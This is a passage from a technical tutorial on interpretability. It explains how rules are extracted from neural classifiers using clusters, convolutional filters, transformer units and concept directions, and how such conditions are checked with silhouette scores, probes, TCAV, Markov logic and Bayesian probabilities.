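A score near 1 means the object lies well inside its cluster, a score near 0 means it is on the border, and a negative score means it is closer on average to another cluster. Message A is 3 away from both B and C, so a = 3. Its distances to D, E and F are 10, 12.04 and 12.53, so b = 11.52 and s = (11.52 − 3) / 11.52 = 0.74. The average over all six messages is 0.67. If C gets its own cluster, the average falls to 0.37 (an object alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention). Both methods indicate two clusters here, and Contreras and colleagues used both to choose the number of clusters for their recipes.

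A cluster still needs a description, which usually comes from counting what its members have in common. A, B and C all contain "parcel" and two of them contain "late", so "delivery problem" is a fair name. A rule can now start with IF message is about a delivery problem. In a larger collection, raw counts can mislead because a word like "please" may be the most common in every cluster, so it is better to compare each word's frequency in the cluster with its frequency elsewhere.

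The label does not record where an object lies within its cluster. A new message at (5, 3) counts as a full member of the delivery cluster and one at (5, 5) as a full member of the password cluster, although the two are closer together than A and B are.

The loss is worse when the classifier depends on a difference within the clusters. Suppose it answers "urgent" whenever the second coordinate is larger than the first. It then flags B and E, one of the three messages in each cluster, so the cluster label gives no information about the classifier's answer, despite the silhouette of 0.67. k-means doesn't use the classifier's answers, so it is worth checking early whether they differ between clusters. If they don't, more clusters may help, but there will be more descriptions to write and fewer examples behind each one.

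### Filters as conditions

The argument about turning the axes does not apply to convolutional networks, long the standard design for images. Each filter in such a network is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The activation function acts on each map separately, so mixing the filters would change the network's output. Individual filters in the last convolutional layer often respond to recognisable objects, such as beds or bathtubs.

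Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, turned these filters into conditions:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and measure how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds. The measure is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the filter's map.
2. Set a threshold for each filter at 0.6 times its mean response plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. The filter is "on" for an image if its response is above the threshold.
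3. Give the table of ons and offs, with each image's class, to a rule learner called FOLD-SE-M.
4. Name the filters that appear in the rules.

When a filter's standard deviation is less than about 57% of its mean, the threshold falls below that mean, so "on" may only mean "not unusually weak".

FOLD-SE-M belongs to a family of algorithms that learn a default and its exceptions, as in "birds fly, unless they are penguins". It adds conditions to a rule so that the rule covers many images of the class and few others. If some wrong images remain, it swaps the right and wrong images and runs again, which produces an exception. One setting limits the ratio of wrong to right images that a default may cover, and another sets the minimum number of images per rule. The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first one that fires decides the class. This is a typical rule before and after naming:

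- IF filter 54 is on AND filter 3 is off AND exception 1 does not apply THEN class 2
- IF bathtub AND NOT bed AND exception 1 does not apply THEN bathroom

The names come from images in which annotators have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to. For each filter, the algorithm takes the ten images with the strongest response, keeps the region where the filter responds, and scores each object by how much of that region it fills. It names the filter after the highest-scoring object and any others within a set margin of it. If cabinets score 0.5, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives "cabinets, door". Padalkar and colleagues call the score IoU, for intersection over union, but it divides the overlap by the area of the region alone. This favours large objects, so a filter that responds to taps could be named after the wall behind them.

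Reducing a filter's response to on or off loses information, but retraining the network can limit how much. Elite BackProp ties each class to a few strongly responding filters. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) went further in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* by adding a training penalty. For each class, the penalty pushes the responses of a chosen set of filters towards 1 and those of all the others towards 0, so rounding changes them little.

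The tests used VGG16, a common convolutional network, on photographs of scenes and on German traffic signs. Each cell on the right gives the fidelity, followed by the total number of conditions in the rule set.

| Task | Network's accuracy | NeSyFOLD | With Elite BackProp | With 0/1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom or bedroom | 97% | 93%, 28 | 93%, 12 | 98%, 5 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 67%, 131 | 70%, 30 | 75%, 8 |
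| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 46%, 131 | 49%, 65 | 63%, 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75%, 418 | 85%, 99 | 95%, 43 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 90% | 78%, 120 | 80%, 36 | 87%, 17 |

Plain NeSyFOLD works with two kinds of room, but with ten its rules contradict the network on more than half of the images. Retraining the network makes the rules match it much more closely. With 0/1 training the rules also classify images more accurately, averaging 87% compared with 75% for plain NeSyFOLD. But the fidelity in that column is measured against the retrained network, so someone who has to explain a classifier already in use would first have to replace it.

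The best results came from assigning filters to classes at random before training. Choosing the filters that already responded most strongly to each class did slightly worse, perhaps because ordinary training hadn't made them suitable for this use. Another variant dropped the usual classification objective and trained only with the 0/1 penalty. Its rules were still right 79% of the time, but they agreed with the network's output on just 24% of images, because that output had never been trained to classify. The rules therefore work fairly well as a classifier but don't explain the network's output.

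All these rules replace only the layers after the last convolutional one, so they can show that "bathtub" led to "bathroom", but not how the network recognised a bathtub. A single filter also does not always correspond to a single object. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) presents a variant that first groups filters with similar maps, so that a condition can refer to the group.

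### The version for vision transformers

Vision transformers, which now dominate image tasks, have no such filters. They cut an image into patches, turn each patch into an embedding, mix information among all the patches in every layer, and classify the image from one summary vector. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) introduces NeSyViT, which replaces the final classification layer with 128 new units and trains the network with three penalties. One pulls images of the same class together, another pushes each unit towards 0 or 1, and the third keeps most units off. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded values, and the naming works as in NeSyFOLD.

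On the same seven tasks, the rules averaged 98% accuracy with only 12 conditions, while an ordinary vision transformer averaged 93%. The difference was largest on the task with ten kinds of room, where the rules reached 94% and the transformer 76%.

These are excellent classifiers, but they don't explain the ordinary transformer. Their accuracies on the room images are 94% and 76%, so the two models must disagree on at least 18% of those images. The conditions may also be less informative than they look. The rules use 2 units for 2 classes, 5 for 5, 12 for 10 and 44 for 43. With roughly one unit per class, many units are probably class detectors. The penalty that groups images by class would encourage this. If so, a rule such as "IF unit 106 is on THEN bedroom" adds little to the answer "bedroom".

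The names are also less reliable. One rule in effect reads IF NOT (water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range) THEN bathroom, which makes sense only because an earlier rule has already identified the bedrooms. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some names are misleading. Of the three units in that rule set, one clearly responds to beds and the other two respond to a mixture of features. Craven described the same problem in hidden units. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute it to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

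### Concept directions and relations between parts

An analyst can also choose a concept first and then look for it in the network. This takes a set of examples with and without the concept and a simple linear classifier, which learns to tell them apart from the network's activations. Its weights form the concept direction v_c, and the condition is

v_c · v > t_c

where v is the embedding of a new object and t_c is a threshold. If the embeddings turn, the direction can turn with them, so the condition doesn't depend on any particular coordinate.

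Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, fed such conditions to a rule learner that handles relations. A cluster label or a filter can express "there is a nose", but some decisions depend on where the nose is. To test this, they built the Picasso dataset of face collages. In one class the eyes, nose and mouth are in their normal places, and in the other they are mixed up. Both classes contain the same parts, so a list of parts can't distinguish them.

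They trained three networks on the task (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50), each with over 99% accuracy, and explained them as follows:

1. For each concept (eyes, mouth, nose), learn a direction from 452 images with the concept marked, and keep 48 more for testing. Individual runs gave different directions, so the final one is an average over several runs.
2. Apply the direction at every location in the network's activation map. The result is a mask that shows where the concept occurs.
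3. Take the largest connected region as the part's position, or the two largest for eyes.
4. Record the relations between parts. Part A counts as above part B if it is higher up and its sideways offset is at most about twice the vertical one.
5. Give these facts to Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming, which learns rules with variables and relations from examples.

Aleph starts from one positive example and writes the most specific rule that describes it. It then looks for a shorter rule that covers more positive examples without covering negative ones, removes the examples it has covered, and starts again. It learned from 100 images, the 50 in each predicted class about which the network was least certain. For VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 the result was:

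IF there is a nose A AND a mouth B AND A is above B AND some part C is above A THEN face

The rule describes a normal face exactly without mentioning eyes, provided that a mixed-up face only swaps parts among their four usual places. A nose with something above it and the mouth below it must then be in the middle, which leaves the top two places for the eyes.

Fidelity on 1,998 images was 99.60% for VGG16, 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50. These images include the 100 used to learn the rules, but the overlap has little effect on the scores. Even if the rules got all 100 right, removing them would leave AlexNet's score at about 99.0%.

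A bigger reservation is that the networks were almost always right on this task, so any correct definition of a normal face would agree with them about 99% of the time, whatever they computed inside. The masks also matched the true positions of the parts only roughly, with overlap scores starting at around 0.22. Rabold and colleagues call the dataset "rather constructed" and concede that they didn't check whether eyes, noses and mouths are the features the networks use. The experiment does show that relational rules can express an explanation that a list of parts can't. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) makes the same case for fields such as biology, where the relations between parts may distinguish the classes.

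An analyst who has no list of concepts can use clustering to find directions. Rabold and colleagues describe an earlier method, automated concept explanations, which runs k-means on the network's internal representations and treats each cluster's centre as a concept. This avoids the labelling, but someone then has to name the clusters.

### Fixing the names first

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces language-anchored decomposition, which needs neither labelled concepts nor retraining. A language model first proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. The phrases may not include the class name. CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, then scores how well each phrase fits each part of an image. To direct CLIP to a location, the method draws a small red circle there and compares the marked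 image with text such as "a photo of pointy ears".

These scores form a table S, with a row for every image location and a column for every phrase. The classifier's activations form another table A, with a row for every location and a column for every channel of the network. The method keeps S fixed and looks for the non-negative table W that best satisfies

A ≈ S Wᵀ

Each column of W is then the direction in the classifier's activations that corresponds to one phrase. The standard technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, learns both tables from the activations, and someone has to name the factors afterwards. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and solves for the strength of each concept at each location.

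Akash and colleagues tested whether the concepts matter to the classifier by adding the most important ones back step by step (insertion) and by removing them (deletion). Higher scores are better for both tests. On 500 classes of everyday images, the method scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. The best competitor, FACE, scored 0.952 and 0.939, but its concepts have no names. When the researchers let the method learn S as well, its deletion score fell to 0.507. The fixed phrases therefore affect which directions the method finds.

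Results on medical images were mixed. On photographs of the retina, the deletion score was 0.954, well ahead of FACE at 0.863, but on skin lesions it was only 0.418. Concepts such as "irregular shape" mostly marked the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin, while the classifier evidently relied on the interior. The method also transferred badly to a vision transformer, where the concept "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head.

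Akash and colleagues produce named concepts but not rules. To get rules, an analyst would have to set a threshold for each concept's strength and pass the results to a learner such as FOLD-SE-M. But every class has its own phrases and its own W, and a rule set that distinguishes cats from foxes would need one vocabulary for both.

### Labels, retraining and wrong names

| Condition | Labelled data beyond the classes | Change to the network | How a wrong name can arise |
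|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster label | None | None | The commonest words don't fit many of the members |
| Filter (NeSyFOLD) | Images with every pixel labelled, or a person to inspect the filters | None in the plain version, retraining in the better ones | A filter responds to several objects, or a large object wins the name |
| Transformer unit (NeSyViT) | The same | A new final layer and retraining | A unit responds to a mixture of features or to the whole class |
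| Concept direction | About 500 marked images per concept | None | The direction follows something that tends to accompany the concept |
| Language-anchored direction | None, but it needs CLIP and a language model | None | CLIP puts a phrase in the wrong place, or two phrases have nearly the same map |

A wrong name doesn't affect any of the scores above. If someone renamed filter 54 from "bathtub" to "refrigerator", the rules would fire on the same images with the same fidelity. Swapping "pointy ears" and "green eyes" would leave the insertion and deletion scores unchanged. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder (2023)* notes a related problem in models that learn their conditions and apply logical rules to them. These models often reach high accuracy with conditions that mix unrelated concepts.

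For text, clusters are the natural starting point because they need no labels and don't change the classifier. For a convolutional network already in use, concept directions are the safer choice if a short list of concepts is known in advance and the budget covers the marking. Language-anchored decomposition is much cheaper and worth trying if the budget doesn't cover it. NeSyViT and 0/1 training suit a team that is still free to choose its model, because they produce a new classifier with readable rules. Whichever method supplies the names, the printed rule should keep the cluster or filter number next to each one, so that a reader who doubts the name "bathtub" can look up the images behind it.

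## Checking the conditions against the embedding geometry

K-means produces clusters from any data, so a rule with high fidelity can still rest on clusters that don't reflect structure in the embeddings, or on cluster names that don't fit. Before relying on a condition such as "recipe belongs to cluster 3", it is worth checking separately whether the embeddings contain that structure, whether the name fits it, and whether the classifier uses it, because a condition can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

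### Is the structure there?

k-means returns k clusters whatever the data look like. Take a large number of points spread evenly along a line, with no groups at all. With k = 2, the algorithm cuts the line in the middle, which reduces J by 75% and gives an average silhouette score of about 0.63. The six customer messages, which do form two groups, scored 0.67.

To judge such scores, the analyst generates artificial data without clusters, with as many points as there are real embeddings, and runs the same algorithm on it perhaps 100 times. If J doesn't fall by a larger percentage on the real data than on nearly all the artificial sets, there is little reason to believe the clusters are real. It is safer to spread the artificial points evenly over a box aligned with the directions in which the real embeddings vary most than to shuffle each coordinate separately. Shuffling is easy, but it destroys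 the correlations between coordinates, so J would fall by a larger percentage on a long thin cloud with no groups than on shuffled versions of that cloud.

Resampling tests whether the clusters are stable. The analyst draws a random 80% of the objects, clusters them again, and finds the new cluster that best matches each old one. The match is the number of objects in both clusters divided by the number in either, ignoring objects that weren't drawn. If 80 of a cluster's 100 drawn recipes end up together with 20 others, the match is 80/120, or 0.67. If a cluster's match averages close to 1 over many draws, the cluster doesn't depend on a few particular recipes.

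Both tests are necessary. The points on the line split at nearly the same place every time, so their clusters are very stable, and only the comparison with artificial data shows that there are no groups. Data with four real groups, clustered with k = 3, would easily pass that comparison, but different samples may merge different pairs of groups, which would make the clusters unstable.

### Does the name fit?

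Probes are the simple classifiers that supply concept directions. A probe's accuracy on its training examples is worthless as evidence, because with embeddings of 768 numbers, a linear probe can almost always separate 500 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Accuracy on held-out examples is the useful measure, and repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how high it can get by chance. For instance, with 48 test examples and two equally common labels, 60% accuracy could plausibly arise by chance.

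Shuffling doesn't detect memorisation. If a collection has several versions of each recipe, a probe can memorise the recipes and do well on held-out versions. A stricter control gives each recipe one random label that all its versions share. If the probe also predicts those labels on held-out versions, at least part of its success on the real property may come from memorisation.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained probes on a network that detects melanoma. For clinical signs such as irregular streaks, the probes were 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60–75% accurate when the negative examples were images without the sign. For rulers and dark corners in the photograph, they were 80–90% accurate. The label "ruler" in a rule would therefore be fairly reliable, but the label "irregular streaks" would not.

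A person can act as the probe for a cluster. Someone who hasn't seen the clusters is given only their names and sorts held-out objects into them. Their sorting should match the real membership much more closely than it would if the names were swapped at random.

A concept direction's name can also be accurate but incomplete. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of artificial images in which they control the shape, colour and texture of every object. When all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red, the concept directions for "red" and "triangle" were almost identical. Held-out accuracy can't reveal this if the held-out images have the same overlap, but comparing the two directions or testing the "red" probe on red squares can.

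### Named concepts and random ones

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) studies models that put named concepts between an existing network and a new final classifier. The network's embeddings stay unchanged, and a learned projection turns each one into a list of concept scores. The final classifier takes only those scores as input.

They call the projection faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the kind of images that the task involves. This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. It concerns whether the projection's outputs match the concepts they are named after, so a projection can meet it even if the original classifier uses none of those concepts.

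These models are often judged by their accuracy on the task. To test this practice, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the named concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, models with random directions were nearly as accurate as models with the same number of named concepts. This is because m random measurements are generally enough to recover embeddings that vary in only m directions. In the same way, x + y and x − 2y are enough to find x and y, although neither combination means anything. The final classifier can then work as if it received the embeddings directly.

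They next used Elements, which has known true concepts and 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained final classifier with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the right class. If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, the fixed rule should work too.

| Where the concept labels came from | Concepts correct | Trained classifier correct | Fixed rule correct |
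|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, true labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show when the fixed rule does poorly. With labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from text descriptions, the fixed rule barely beats guessing (3%). Models trained on photographs have difficulty with artificial shapes on a white background, so labels for ordinary photographs may well be better.

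Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose two diagnostics. One detects concept examples that look too different from the task's images. A classifier is trained to distinguish the two sets of embeddings, and its error rate ε gives a distance of about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no errors. Across pairs of the four Elements image sets, this distance correlated above 0.9 with the projection's error. The diagnostic needs no concept labels for the task, so it takes little effort to run on any concept direction learned from images outside the task.

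The other diagnostic looks for systematic labelling errors, such as "boat" on every picture of water. Random errors tend to average out in training, as the row with 25% noise shows, but errors that correlate with the embedding don't. The measure is less convincing in practice, because it ranks Grounding DINO as the best of the three labelling models, with an average correlation of 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet Grounding DINO did worst with the fixed rule. The fixed rule is the better test if even a small set of images with true concept labels is available.

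### Verifying properties with hybrid Markov logic

Some claims about an embedding concern pairs of objects, for example that papers with nearby embeddings belong to the same field. Shakya, Thapa Magar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Verification of Embeddings with Hybrid Markov Logic*, test such claims by checking whether one network's embeddings fit the same properties as well as a reference network's do. Someone who has retrained a network could use this method to check whether the old conditions still apply.

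1. Write the properties. In the experiment below, one is purely logical: if two papers are neighbours in the citation graph, they have the same class. The other mixes geometry and logic: (distance between x and y < 0.5) × (x and y have the same class).
2. Soften the distance test. A smooth function replaces the sharp threshold, so distances of 0.49 and 0.51 count almost equally.
3. Give each property a weight. Markov logic then assigns every possible state of affairs x the probability P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢsᵢ(x)). Here sᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which a logical property holds, or the total value of a mixed one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a weight of 0.7, each extra case in which a logical property holds roughly doubles the probability.
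4. Learn the weights from the reference network. The program finds the most probable state twice, once with the reference distances fixed and once with them free, and adjusts the weights according to the difference. The geometry varies across the embedding space, so up to 200 groups of cases can have their own weights.
5. Find the most probable state with a mixed integer linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Each fact becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and each distance becomes a continuous variable. Logic turns into inequalities: c stands for "a AND b" if c ≤ a, c ≤ b and c ≥ a + b − 1. Straight segments approximate the curved function from step 2.
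6. Fix the distances from the network under test and solve the program with the logical part of the property forced to be true, then forced to be false. The two results give an upper and a lower bound on the property's probability. Do the same with the reference network's distances.
7. Repeat this for a sample of cases and compare the two networks' average bounds with Welch's t-test. The property fails if either bound differs significantly (p ≤ 0.05).

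Shakya and colleagues compared three kinds of graph network (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) on three citation datasets. They also added noise to each graph that left classification accuracy roughly unchanged. The table gives the t-values for Cora, one of the datasets. A t-value above about 2 or below about -2 is a failure.

| Reference | Network tested | Original: upper, lower | Noisy: upper, lower |
|---|---|---|---|
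| GCN | GraphSAGE | −0.69, 1.21 | 2.23, 2.71 |
| GCN | GAT | −0.66, 0.55 | −1.53, −1.19 |
| GraphSAGE | GCN | 0.40, 1.83 | −0.83, −0.34 |
| GraphSAGE | GAT | 6.25, 1.37 | 7.33, 5.44 |
| GAT | GCN | 2.02, 0.56 | −1.65, 0.33 |
| GAT | GraphSAGE | −0.91, 0.77 | −0.96, −1.15 |

"Verified" here means only that the test found no significant difference from the reference. This doesn't prove that nearby papers share a class, and nothing checks the reference itself. A small sample also makes a pass more likely, because real differences are harder to detect.

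The outcome can depend on which network is the reference. On the original graph, GAT clearly fails against GraphSAGE, but GraphSAGE passes against GAT. Shakya and colleagues conclude that noise significantly alters the meaning of the embeddings in several cases. However, at a cut-off of 2, six of the 18 comparisons across all three datasets fail on the original graphs and seven fail on the noisy ones. The properties and the encoding work well for stating precisely what an embedding should satisfy, but the pass marks should be interpreted with caution.

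### Does the classifier use it?

All the tests so far can give the same results for two classifiers that work in different ways. The urgency classifier from the customer-message example flags one message in each cluster, while a classifier that flags a message when the first coordinate is above 5 would flag exactly the password cluster. The embeddings are the same, so the clusters are equally stable and the name "password problem" fits equally well. These tests can detect an artificial cluster, a wrong name or concept examples from the wrong kind of image, but not a condition that the classifier ignores, because that depends on what the classifier does with the embedding.

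The best-known test for use is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It starts with a concept direction v, for which random examples serve as the ones without the concept. For an input x with embedding a, let h(a) be the score that the rest of the network gives to a class. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative:

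S(x) = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε goes to 0

This is the rate at which the class score rises when the embedding moves slightly towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means the concept nearly always raises the class score, a score near 0 means it nearly always lowers it, and 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

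Training a probe on random images also produces a direction, which may score high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe, typically 500 times, with new random examples each time, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of directions learned from random images, which is a more direct control.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. They trained four networks with captions of varying reliability, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied by network. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used two very distinct concepts.

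#### What later work found

Later studies found several ways the TCAV score can mislead, one of which is that it counts only the sign of S(x). In the customer message example, the urgency classifier's score is the second coordinate minus the first, so its gradient is (−1, 1). The direction from the centre of the delivery cluster to the centre of the password cluster is (8, 6), or (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. S(x) is then −0.2 for every message, and the TCAV score is 0, which makes password problems appear to count heavily against urgency. The effect is weak, however, because a step of length 1 in this direction lowers the classifier's score by only 0.2, while a step of the same length along the gradient changes it by 1.41. If the analyst had only messages A and C as delivery examples and D and E as password examples, the direction would be (6.5, 7.5), S(x) would be positive, and the TCAV score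 would be 1.

More data doesn't always fix this. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of the direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirms this on image, tabular, text and image-text models. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling, because S(x) kept changing sign for inputs where it was close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples into several runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

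Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) disagree in *α-TCAV*. They train one direction on all the examples and replace the yes/no count with the average of Φ(S(x)/τ(x)), where τ(x) is the standard error of S(x) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input with S = −0.2 and τ = 0.2 then counts as 0.16 instead of 0. Under a normal model, another setting of the formula matches the average of the split runs with about a third less variance. Their approach seems preferable because it shows when the evidence is weak, but averaging several runs is a reasonable fallback for anyone using existing TCAV software.

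A stable direction can still be wrong. Suppose the first number in an embedding is the concept plus background noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), although the concept affects only the first number. A class score that equals the second number doesn't depend on the concept, yet S(x) is −1 for every input and the TCAV score is 0. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that the widely used probes based on support vector machines can fail in this way, giving arbitrary scores for a concept to which the model is insensitive. In the example, subtracting the average embedding without the concept from the average with it gives the right direction, (1, 0). Wenkmann and Garreau found that this difference of means also gave the most stable directions for a given computing time.

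Overlapping concepts also make TCAV scores hard to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which triangles were the only red objects. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of the class's definition. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so they think it unlikely that it used red. But red guarantees a triangle in that dataset, so the network could have used it as an extra clue and still recognised other triangles by shape. Testing the network on images of striped red squares would help show whether it uses red.

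TCAV results can also depend on the layer. In the original version of Elements, probes for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer tested, but "cross" influenced one class positively in one layer and negatively in the next. Layers disagreed completely for only 5.5% of the concept-class pairs in Elements and 2.1% in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but a TCAV result from a single layer is still weak support for a rule.

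#### How much of the output a condition can recover

A related check is whether the conditions retain enough information to reproduce the classifier's output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, derive a bound for concepts from which a decoder can rebuild the embedding:

smallest possible output error ≤ output error after rebuilding ≤ L × rebuilding error

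All three are root-mean-square errors, and L is the most the output can change per unit of distance in the embedding space. For cluster labels, the natural decoder replaces each embedding with its cluster's centre, so the rebuilding error is √(J/n) for n objects. The six messages have J = 24, which gives a rebuilding error of 2. L is √2 for the urgency classifier, so the output error can't exceed 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

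The actual output error is 2.45, and the classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 2.65, so the clusters account for only 14% of the variance in the scores. This is a strong reason not to use them in rules for this classifier. A low error would show that the clusters carry enough information to reproduce the output, but not that the classifier uses them.

### Rules based on cosine similarity

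In *Rule Extraction in Trained Feedforward Deep Neural Networks*, Negro and Pons (2024) try to link the rules to the network as they extract them. Their algorithm, COLOSSUS, computes the cosine similarity between the vector Z of a layer's weighted sums and the vector T of the weights that the layer's units give to one input. If the similarity is above a threshold, the algorithm marks that input as critical. It does this layer by layer to trace a path from the features to the class.

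The comparison makes some sense, because Z is the sum of the T vectors, each multiplied by its input's value, plus the biases. A high similarity means an input's contribution points the same way as the total. But an input with large values can dominate Z just because of its units. In the wine data, one of the two test cases, the only critical feature was proline, whose values run from 278 to 1,680. Most other features have far smaller values. Negro and Pons don't mention rescaling the inputs, so proline's units may explain why it was chosen.

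The rest of the rule comes mostly from the data. For wine, the algorithm added three more features because they had the highest entropy in the dataset. Each class's rule then requires every feature to lie between its minimum and maximum for that class, so each wine satisfies its own class's ranges by construction. Many wines satisfy the ranges of two classes, and a distance function has to decide between them:

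distance = (value − minimum) + (maximum − value)

In the formula as printed, the wine's value cancels out, so the distance equals the width of the class's range. Any tie between the same two classes therefore goes to the same class, regardless of the wine.

The rules were 97% accurate on wine and 95% on breast cancer, but that accuracy was measured against the true labels, not the network's predictions. For both datasets, the critical input features were the same for every class, so the part of the rule that comes from the network can't explain why it predicted one class rather than another. COLOSSUS may be useful for choosing which features to examine, but using a cosine similarity computed from the network's weights to build a rule doesn't mean the rule describes the network.

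## Attaching probabilities to rules and explanations

Even when a rule is built from stable, accurately named clusters, its prediction can differ from the network's on some inputs. Readers can use a probability attached to the rule to judge how often to expect this, provided they know what it measures. Three probabilities are in common use, and they can have very different values for the same decision.

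### Network agreement, label agreement and likelihood

Suppose a rule concludes "like" and fires on 200 held-out recipes. The network also predicts "like" for 188 of them, so the rule's precision, the chance that the network predicts "like" when the rule fires, is 188/200 = 0.94. The users liked 170 of the recipes, so the chance that the true label is "like" when the rule fires is 170/200 = 0.85.

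Precision is the right number to report when explaining the network, while label agreement is useful for predicting what people like. Printing the label agreement of 0.85 next to the explanation would suggest that the network departs from the rule on 15% of these recipes instead of 6%.

Both shares come from a sample, so they need a margin of error. The Wilson interval works well for shares close to 1. For a share p observed in n cases, the 95% interval is

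[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives about 0.90 to 0.97 for network agreement and 0.79 to 0.89 for label agreement. If a rule fires on only six cases and the network agrees on all six, its precision is 1.00, but the interval runs from 0.61 to 1.00. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a zero-width interval here, even though six cases leave the precision uncertain.

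The interval doesn't account for luck in choosing the rule. If 1,000 candidate rules each have a true precision of 0.8 and each fire on 20 cases, about 12 of them will get a perfect score by chance, and an algorithm that keeps the best scorers will keep those. The 200 cases must therefore not be used to find or select the rule. They should also be independent. If ten users supplied 20 recipes each, the real margin of error is probably wider, and it is safer to resample whole users than single recipes.

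An explanation can also show the chance of seeing a feature value given the decision (the likelihood), as the probability graph in the food study by Contreras and colleagues does. Suppose the network answers "like" for 70% of recipes. Cluster 3 contains 20% of the recipes with that answer and 50% of the others. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(like | cluster 3) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48

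A reader who sees 0.2 next to "cluster 3" can't tell whether the cluster counts for or against the decision. Here it counts against "like", because membership lowers the probability of "like" from 0.70 to 0.48. If cluster 3 held only 5% of the disliked recipes, the printed number would still be 0.2, but membership would raise the probability to 0.90. Printing the likelihood for both answers, or just the probability of "like" with and without the feature, would be clearer.

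### Learning and querying a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can hold all of these probabilities at once, along with those for combinations of features. An analyst can build one as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per input. Its columns hold the feature values, the cluster label, whether each rule fired, and the classifier's answer. Divide continuous features such as calories into a few bands.
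2. Choose the arrows, either by hand or with a search that adds, removes and reverses arrows and keeps the changes that improve a score.
3. Fill in each variable's probability table by counting rows. Add a small constant to every count, so that a combination missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero.
4. To answer a query, fix the known values, add up the joint probability over all values of the unknown ones, and divide by the total probability of what is known.

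A common score for step 2 is the Bayesian information criterion, which is the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty of ½ ln n for each free number in the tables, where n is the number of rows. With 1,000 recipes in the proportions above, an arrow between "cluster 3" and "like" raises the log-likelihood by about 44 and the penalty by 3.5, so the search keeps it. With only 40 recipes in the same proportions, the arrow raises the log-likelihood by 1.76 and the penalty by 1.84, so the search leaves it out. An arrow may therefore be missing only because there wasn't enough data.

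The finished network can combine evidence. Suppose that "like" has arrows to "cluster 3" and "low calories", and that 60% of liked recipes and 30% of disliked ones are low in calories. For a low-calorie recipe in cluster 3, the odds of "like" are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.5) × (0.6/0.3) ≈ 1.87, or a probability of 0.65. If the calories are unknown, the last factor drops out and the probability is 0.48 again. The multiplication assumes that cluster and calories are independent once we know whether the recipe is liked. If cluster 3 consists mostly of salads, this assumption is false and the network needs another arrow.

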